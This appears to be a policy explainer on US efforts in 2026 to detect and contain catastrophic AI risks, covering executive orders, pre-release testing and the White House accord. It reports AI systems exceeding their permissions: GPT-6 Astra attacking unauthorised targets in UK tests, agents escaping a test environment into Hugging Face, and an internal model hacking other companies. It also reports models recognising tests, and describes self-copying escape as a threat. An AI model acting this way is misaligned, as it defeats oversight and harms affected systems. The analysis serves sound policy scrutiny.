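# Whether the United States can detect and contain catastrophic AI risks, and how officials weigh them against AI leadership

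## What has to be detected and contained, and who in Washington is responsible

An AI catastrophe is an event, caused or enabled by artificial intelligence, that kills very large numbers of people, brings down vital services such as power and water, or permanently ends human control. The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them, so much depends on what the United States government can detect and contain. Detection means the government learns of a dangerous capability, behaviour or incident in time to act. Containment means stopping a dangerous system, or limiting its access and spread, before the harm becomes catastrophic.

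### Three routes to catastrophe

The most familiar route to catastrophe is misuse, where a model helps people do harm intentionally. Suppose a small group with some laboratory training wants to release a pathogen. It keeps failing at a step that an experienced virologist would know how to fix, until a model explains what went wrong. A model could similarly help attackers exploit software flaws in a city's water system.

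Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a mild, real example, in which a test model from Anthropic submitted visa applications. This was the first case before the White House's new AI task force. In a catastrophic case, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) would copy itself to outside computers and keep working there after its developer had shut down the original.

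AI can also speed up its own development. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes this "recursive self-improvement" as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. A company might hand the training of its next model to thousands of AI agents and finish in weeks what used to take a year. This would not kill anyone directly, but the model that outside testers examined in March would no longer be the one the company runs in May, and both misuse and loss of control would come with less warning.

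Official definitions cover only part of what has to be detected and contained. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June directive on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies, defines "AI incident response" in terms of degraded performance, lost data, malfunctions and attacks on AI systems. That wording does not cover a terrorist's use of a model that is working properly. The memorandum's definition of "controllability" comes closer to describing detection and containment, because it means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. However, it applies to the systems that national security agencies themselves use.

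### Four tests of adequacy

Suppose a company has trained but not yet released a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs the electric grid. Whether the government is equipped for this depends on the answers to four questions.

- Does the government see the danger? It does so only if its own testers find the capability, the company reports it, or an employee or an intelligence source passes it on.
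- Does it see the danger soon enough? Before release, officials still have choices. If the company publishes the model's trained parameters (an open-weight release), anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it.
- May it act? Officials who know everything about the model may still have no legal power to delay its release or to order a shutdown.
- Would the action work? An order to switch off the company's servers does nothing about a copy that a foreign intelligence service stole last week.

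A good score on one question does not make up for a bad score on another, because the government needs testing to know when to intervene and legal authority to do so. The hacking example is also an easy one, since testers can check for that skill directly. A model that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards would be harder to detect.

### How federal policy got here

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. He signed another order that month that revoked "certain existing AI policies and directives" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan (Crowdfund Insider, *Executive Order Signed to Maintain US Leadership in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025).

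The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, summarizes it as a call to examine and remove regulations that hinder American AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against what the fact sheet calls an inconsistent and costly regime of state laws. In March 2026 he proposed a legislative framework. The White House's list of its topics in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) includes children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, but not catastrophic risk.

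Security had become a higher priority by the summer. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He still credited American leadership to a refusal to over-regulate, but he added that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" and set up a voluntary channel for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The same month, NSPM-11 replaced the Biden-era National Security Memorandum 25. On 29 September, executives of six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audit. El Cronista, in *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, names the companies as Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing.

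The administration took up the dangers of frontier models again within about eighteen months of scrapping its predecessor's policy, but it did not restore the 2023 legal requirement that developers of the largest models give the federal government information about them. Under the 2026 order and accord, developers provide that information voluntarily.

The Force's name reflects an order that Trump also issued on 29 September. The Hindustan Times printed the order in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. It tells executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits. The order keeps the definition of AI already in federal statute, which is broad enough to include a bank's credit-scoring software, whereas "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost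 everything. MeriTalk reports in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted one, any statute that relies on the old definition could change in scope.

### Who does what

No single agency is responsible for AI risk. The closest to a specialist body is the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The Energy Department contributes the national laboratories and their supercomputers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a plan to join these into one AI platform for scientific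 research. Most of the other duties come from the June order and the June memorandum.

| Body | Part in detecting or containing AI risks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Evaluates models and works on technical standards | WilmerHale |
| National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency | Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models"; its AI Security Center helps willing companies protect their models | Federal Register; White House |
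| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency | Issues binding directives on civilian federal networks; helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | Federal Register |
| National cyber director, Sean Cairncross | Advises the NSA on which models to designate; helps to run the working group on the accord | Federal Register; Stan |
| Department of War, formerly Defense | Buys and tests military AI; sets policy on autonomous weapons; its undersecretary Emil Michael is to build a reporting system for AI companies | White House; Stan |
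| Energy Department | Applies its laboratories and computers to national security work; joins the NSA in helping companies secure their models | White House |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal policy, reviews risks and makes recommendations | Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) |

The June order oddly separates expertise from decision-making. CAISI is the civilian body that evaluates models, but its parent department only gives advice, and the NSA director decides which models to designate as covered frontier models. He bases that decision on cyber capabilities alone, so a model that could coach an amateur through growing a pathogen but had ordinary hacking skills would not qualify. One defence is that the NSA knows cyberattack better than anyone else in government and can build classified tests for it, and that a narrow criterion is easier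 to apply than a broad one. But the order's route to early access leaves out biological misuse and most of what people mean by loss of control.

The order's section on frontier models explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release. The agencies' stronger powers apply mostly to the government itself. CISA's directives bind civilian agencies, not AI developers. NSPM-11 requires agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which would reduce a developer's revenue but would not shut down its model.

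One clause of that memorandum makes it harder for developers to contain a dangerous model. It requires the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, because a supplier should not be able to switch off a commander's tools in the middle of a battle. But if Anthropic or OpenAI found a dangerous fault in a model on a classified network, the company could not withdraw the model without that approval, and the government would have to judge the fault for itself quickly. The clause matters more as the government deploys more of these systems. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

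### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force on 4 October 2026. According to Fortune, he said its purpose is to make sure that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and that all Americans' interests are safe. The Force reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering at the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

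The Force also includes Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Wiles, according to a Wall Street Journal account of the charter cited in the Hindustan Times article *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

According to the same account, the charter leaves the management of AI risks primarily to industry. The Force is to review those risks, examine how the government now learns of hacks and breaches, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. It may also consider new duties, and *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the charter raises the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to notify the government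 of security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. The Force's report to Trump is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. The charter allows the period to be extended or the Force's functions to be transferred to an agency. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that members also agreed at the meeting to commission a separate risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. That report has three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection; biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability".

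Those subjects are broader than the June order's cyber criterion, and they match misuse and loss of control fairly well. They do not explicitly include AI that speeds up its own development, though the council could consider it under model control. Sacks co-chairs the council and also takes part in the Force, so the outside assessment will not be very independent.

Opinions differ on what the task force can achieve. Its chair oversees the intelligence agencies, and some of its members can turn a recommendation into an order within days. Kupor has also said that officials will not take the companies' word for their safety work. "We're not just going to sit around and wait", he told CNBC, in remarks that MeriTalk reports in *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, and he raised the idea of outside auditors whose findings the government could check. But the first meeting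 took up no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, objected that the task force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her objection concerns the government's legal power to act, since a task force working under existing authorities cannot add to them.

The Justice Department has since set up a counterpart, which coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, in the National Law Review, dates the announcement to 5 November and the underlying memorandum to 13 October. Prosecutors can deter and punish people who misuse a model, but they can do much less about a system that escapes its operators without anyone intending a crime. On 4 December, the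 Force had ten weeks left on its own timetable.

### Congress

Only Congress could impose lasting legal duties on AI companies, and no single committee there is responsible for AI. The Senate Commerce Committee has led on AI legislation, while the House Science Committee (2026) prepared a hearing on the AI Action Plan for 14 January. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records of chip licences for China in November, and the Senate Banking Committee scheduled testimony on the same trade for 3 December. Lawmakers have also been trying to attach chip controls to the annual defence bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee handled Clayton's confirmation. If a foreign service stole a frontier model, most of these committees would have grounds to investigate part of the case, but none would have jurisdiction over all of it.

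Democrats are about to take control of both chambers of Congress. In the November 2026 midterms they won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to the count Lau and colleagues gave on 1 December. AI was part of the reason. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

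From January, the majorities will be able to issue subpoenas and control hearings, which will mainly affect what the government and the public can see. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how CAISI's mission has changed, how staffing changes have affected its capacity and independence, and how far budget cuts have weakened CISA. Giving the government new powers to act would be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. The Democrats have neither number by themselves, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, so a law he opposed would need many Republican votes. That support is possible, since more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. The caucus plans to examine the causes of AI incidents and help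 write bills, but it is an informal group and cannot compel anyone to testify.

Democrats also disagree about which kind of committee should do this work. A select committee, which a chamber creates for one subject, could follow a single danger from the chip to the model to the intelligence report, with staff who do nothing else. The standing committees already have legislative authority and experienced staff, and a new panel might compete with them for witnesses and credit. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to Semafor reporting that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers. He lost the Democratic leadership vote on 1 December to Chuck Schumer,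 who has not stated his position.

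## Testing models before they are released

No federal law requires developers to show the government a new model, so officials who want to find dangerous capabilities before release depend on tests that developers agree to. Trump set up the current arrangement in the order he signed on 2 June 2026, and at the start of August his officials finished a confidential framework for carrying it out.

### How a test works

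If a company has trained a model with unusual hacking skill and wants to launch it in about a month, a government test would go roughly as follows.

1. The company decides whether to hand the model over, and in which version. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework calls for a high-security environment and detailed logs of who opens the model.
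2. The director of the NSA decides whether the model's cyber skills are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model".
3. Testers choose the tasks and measure how well the model does them, with its safeguards off and then on. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it.
4. The agencies share their assessments with the developer "as appropriate", in the order's words, so officials decide how much the company learns.
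5. The company decides whether to release the model, hold it back or strengthen its safeguards first.

In the third step, testers measure the model both with and without its safeguards, which include its training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters (classifiers) that screen its inputs and outputs. Testing without safeguards shows what the model is able to do, while testing with them shows what a customer could get out of it, including one who knows the common tricks for getting around a refusal.

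Suppose the model completes 60% of practice break-ins without safeguards and 5% with them. The company may judge the model by the 5% rate because its customers will only use the version with safeguards. A security official also has to worry about the 60% rate, because a spy who steals the model's trained parameters can remove the safeguards.

### The 30-day review and its exemptions

The order published by the White House allows developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Trusted partners are organisations that get a model early so they can repair their own systems before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic had already released a model called Mythos this way in April, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

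Thirty days is a maximum, and the period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A company could hand a model over on Monday, send it to partners on Friday and still comply with the order. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an unsigned draft had provided for 90 days. Trump called off an initial signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month is enough for automated hacking tests but short for biology, where the most informative experiment has novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help and can take much longer.

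The August framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one (the developer keeps the trained parameters to itself) that has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses "national security risks". People Axios interviewed said the framework defines neither term clearly. National security risks could include help with biological weapons, but the classified benchmark in the June order measures only cyber skills. In September, a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government in effect expects companies to know when they are making a new frontier model.

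Few people can check these accounts, because the White House has not published the framework. Officials showed the final version to selected companies in August but did not let them scan or photograph it. Defenders of this secrecy cite national security and continuing changes to the document, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do badly on them. But he saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. The government could easily keep the tasks secret and still publish what counts as a fail.

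The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This exemption is not in the June order, which defines covered models by cyber capability alone, so officials could end it without a new order. They told companies on 4 August that they were considering doing so.

Supporters of open models have a serious case. Outside researchers can inspect and repair an open model, smaller firms can build on it without paying a rival, and defenders can run it on their own networks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source laboratories already fear government review will favour closed, "government-approved" products. As long as open models trail the best closed ones, testers will usually have seen a given capability in a closed model before it appears in an open one.

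The last point helps officials prepare, but it does not make the release of a particular open model any safer. If testers miss a danger in a closed model, its developer can still withdraw it or tighten its filters, but nobody can do that with an open model once it is released. Testing before release therefore matters most for open models, which the framework exempts.

### When a company declines or a test goes badly

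The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, penalise companies that decline to take part, or set a procedure for models that test badly. Under its terms, a company could receive an alarming test result and release the model the next day.

Events in June suggested that the review was not voluntary in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes from these events that the review is voluntary in name only.

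Similarly, according to Mondaq's legal analysis *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage could make taking part close to compulsory. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also described soft compliance, in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk in its model. Her comments appear in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

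The New York Times reporters Sanger and Volz called the same review "full of loopholes" in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. Each description is accurate for different companies. Officials have a great deal of informal power over a large American developer that sells to the government and needs its goodwill, but little over a firm they did not invite to the meeting or one that publishes its models' parameters.

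Informal power lets the government act quickly. The Commerce Department acted within days, while Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier models. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But nobody knows in advance which test result will bring a restriction. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that no one has a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box". A company that fears an unpredictable delay has a reason to submit its model late or share as little about it as it can, so testers would learn less.

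### The Commerce Department's testing centre

CAISI has been the main federal body for testing models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI announced work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, but White House officials told it to take the announcement down, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. All of these arrangements depend on the companies' consent.

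The centre used to publish some of its findings. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart reported tests they had run on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models were released. In September 2025 its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* compared Chinese models with American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre did not need DeepSeek's agreement to run these tests, because anyone can download the models.

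In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order. The centre continued to test models internally. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing developers ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. The guidance included no test results.

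A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, so it is reasonable to withhold some details. That risk does not justify stopping publication entirely, because the centre could leave out the methods and still publish which model it tested, for which dangers and with what overall result. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from 8 November, draws a comparison with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles into walls and share the data with the public.

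The centre is small and has had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his appointment. The Hindustan Times reports that some officials attribute the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The next director left after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, now does both jobs.

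The centre receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, about one-eighth of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute. Congress also allotted the American institute "up to" $10 million in the 2024 budget, so its funding does not seem to have grown while models have become far more capable. The $10 million probably understates US spending on testing, because the NSA runs its own tests from a classified budget. But the NSA specialises in cyberattacks, so the shortage of money matters more for testing biological and loss-of-control risks.

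OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is unusual for a company being tested. One explanation is that developers would rather deal with civilian specialists they know than with unfamiliar intelligence officials.

### Who the testers report to

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this to the news site The Information. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former government officials, that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

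Critics worry that political appointees could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry, or to punish a company that the president dislikes. The administration's treatment of Anthropic gives the second worry some basis. An informal arrangement is also a problem because it leaves few records of who asked for a change and why.

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people who decide AI policy. About six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Some outsiders also think that being nearer the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.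 It instead gave a statement that cited the Super Intelligence Force, the risk report from the president's science council and continued American leadership.

The coordination argument is plausible, since a warning that takes weeks to reach the White House is of little use during a 30-day review. It supports faster reporting to the White House, but the same finding could go to Congress or the public at the same time. Because the centre no longer publishes assessments, outsiders cannot compare its findings with what officials later say about a model, so they could not detect interference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the country should not accept AI systems on faith in institutions rather than on verifiable evidence.

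The White House accord may add another check. The companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies also choose their own evaluators. One answer is that government testers can use classified knowledge of real attacks, and a company cannot fire them over an unwelcome result.

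### What a British test of GPT-6 Astra found

The British institute still publishes test results, and on 28 September 2026 it reported tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that testers gave the model a task in a simulated computer network and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. In 29.2% of runs, Astra went beyond the targets it had permission to attack and, without being asked, compromised others through software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

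Most capability tests measure whether a model can do something harmful when a person asks. This test also produced evidence of what a model does without being asked, which is closer to loss of control than to misuse. A benchmark that scored only hacking skill could have counted the same runs as successes.

Both percentages count completed attacks, so they reflect both how likely a model is to leave its assigned targets and how likely it is to succeed once it has. Astra may have strayed more often than Sol, or it may have strayed about as often and failed less. Counting attempts separately from completions would help to distinguish the two. The difference hardly matters to someone who runs the network, but a developer would need to know which problem to fix. The 29.2% rate also doesn't apply to ordinary customers, who use the model with its classifiers on and mostly for tasks unrelated to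 hacking.

OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about three weeks before the British report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had also submitted the model for American review and called the process "productive". The administration did not have to publish its own testers' findings. Even if they saw the same behaviour, the June order would not have barred the model's release on that basis, because it sets no maximum rate of unauthorised attacks.

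### What tests miss

Some models can detect that they are being tested. The clues may be a company with an invented name, a network without ordinary traffic or an unrealistically neat dilemma. In one case in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the model wrote "I think you're testing me". If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

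Good results are therefore weaker evidence than bad ones. A model that attacks systems it should have left alone shows that such behaviour is possible, but one that leaves them alone may have done so only because it recognised the exercise. Bad results can also mislead, since a model might act more recklessly on a network it takes for a simulation than on a real one. Testers can make the setting more realistic and examine the model's intermediate reasoning, but neither method establishes for certain how the model would behave outside a test.

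Tests tied to release also come late. By the time officials receive a near-final version, the company's own staff may have used the model for months, and a thief could have stolen it. The testing can itself go wrong, as it did in July when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If a company keeps its strongest model for its own engineers, there is no release date, so the 30-day period never begins. The company could still use that model to build the next one, so tests tied to release would miss a case in which AI speeds up its own development.

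After release, a model can gain abilities it lacked during testing. A customer might connect it to a web browser, a company's email and a payment account, or run hundreds of copies that divide up a task. The developer may also retrain it. The June order does not provide for a second review after such changes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing them, even on jobs as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so an agent that made a serious mistake along the way would still pass.

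### How well testing meets the four tests

The government is most likely to detect a danger if it involves hacking and the model comes from a large American company that cooperates. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency wants to see more models and has a key role in the testing programme, though its deputy director would not say which companies take part. Cooperation has already produced important information. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office confirmed that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies and the companies assessed the findings together and saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. But the companies found the problem and chose to report it.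 Otherwise, the agencies would have had to depend on their own tests, which are narrower.

The preference for testing near-final models makes results more accurate, because testers get the version that customers will use. But it also means that a serious finding arrives after the company has announced a release date and signed up customers, and a month is little time to retrain a model. An early test followed by a shorter check of the final version would catch more, though it would add work for a centre with $10 million a year.

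The government's legal authority to act on a bad test result is uncertain. The June order grants none, but the Commerce Department can still use export-control law, as it did with Anthropic. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. That would give officials firmer authority and make it harder for them to use that authority against a company for political reasons.

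Whether the action would work depends on the model. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 kept a closed model within a small group until officials were satisfied. The same request would have no effect on a foreign developer that publishes its model's parameters. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China. CAISI can download and test such a model on the day it appears, as it did with DeepSeek's, and then warn hospitals and utilities what to prepare for, but an attacker could also have downloaded it by then.

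## Seeing what happens inside the companies

If a company finishes training a model in January and plans to give it to trusted partners in June, officials would get access through the federal review in May at the earliest. By then, thousands of copies may have spent months writing the company's software, running experiments and preparing to train the next model. If the model tends to get around its restrictions, it will have had its first chances to do so on the company's own network, and faults in its work may have carried over into the next model.

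Companies are using more AI in their own research. OpenAI (2026) reports that its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 worth. These figures don't measure how much the agents speed up research.

The evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up is mixed. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) compare two measurements. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models began a higher trend in capabilities, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. To settle the matter, officials would need to know how often people check the work of AI agents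 and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. IFP notes that companies disclose most of this information only partly or not at all.

### Four ways to look inside

| Method | What officials could learn | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports triggered by training compute | That a very large training run is under way, and how the model did in safety tests | Little paperwork, but the government needs a legal power to compel it | The size of a training run is a rough guide to danger |
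| Published safety plans | How a company intends to assess and limit risks | Low | A plan does not show whether the company follows it |
| Outside auditors | Whether the company's controls work | Fees and staff time | The company usually picks the auditor and the scope |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Daily practice, including with unreleased models | High, with some risk of leaks | Few people are qualified, and the company can narrow their access |

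The federal government has already tried the first method, mandatory reporting. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require these reports. They went to the Commerce Department and also covered computing clusters large enough to train the most powerful models, according to SC Media's *4 takeaways from Biden administration's update to AI security goals*.

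The order's threshold was 10^26 computing operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 of them would take about four months.

A compute threshold gives early notice because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training. Officials can also apply one without first agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. But better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing, and a company can make a finished model more capable by connecting it to tools or running many copies together. A threshold set in 2023 would gradually miss more of the models officials care about, so it works best as a way to choose which models to inspect more closely. No federal reporting requirement has replaced Biden's, though California uses the same figure to define a frontier model.

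### State laws and the attempt to override them

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Both require frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Both also cover models that a company uses only internally, which the federal pre-release review does not cover. California protects employees who report a catastrophic danger and requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks they find in internal use.

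Employees, journalists and courts can hold a company to its published framework, but they learn much less from it about what the company has done recently. IFP notes that neither law requires information specific to automated AI research or would have obliged OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

The Trump administration has been trying to weaken state AI laws since its order of December 2025. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* describes three tools:

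- The attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department publishes a list of laws it considers "onerous". The list must include any that may compel developers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution.
- States that want certain federal broadband money have to meet conditions on their AI laws.

The second tool could be the most relevant here, because the California and New York laws mostly require disclosure. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress. Supporters of an earlier moratorium on state AI laws could not find even 50 votes in the Senate, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*.

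David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued for the order by pointing to more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and "50 states running in 50 directions". He has a point about frontier models, because the same model runs in California and New York, and a state office has no access to classified intelligence about who might steal it. A single federal standard would suit the problem better, but the December order did not contain one. American frontier developers have few binding duties, and some of those would disappear if the courts struck down the two state laws now.

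In October 2025, Transformer proposed a compromise in which Congress would pass a federal law on frontier safety, with transparency duties and formal authority for CAISI, and in exchange override state laws on those subjects only. Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, two writers on AI policy, had suggested a wider bargain that would override more state law. Transformer objected that every exemption added to win over Democrats would probably lose Republican votes. Neither proposal has become law.

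### The White House accord

The White House's answer to the problem is the one-page accord of 29 September 2026. Six executives signed it: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* also lists attendees of the White House meeting who did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and executives of AMD and Palantir. The lack of signatures from Microsoft and Amazon matters most, since both develop their own general-purpose models.

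The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which commits each company to four things:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
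2. It gives an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It works with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
4. It designates an independent committee of its board to receive the teams' and auditors' reports and make sure the company acts on them.

The first commitment improves on the June order because it applies during training, long before any release. The accord does not mention AI that speeds up AI research, although controls on a model's access to systems would address part of that danger.

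Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or set a common method of testing. The findings go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to share them with the government or the public. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring missed half of its agents' attempts to break rules, the directors would know, but Jay Clayton's task force would rely on the company to report it.

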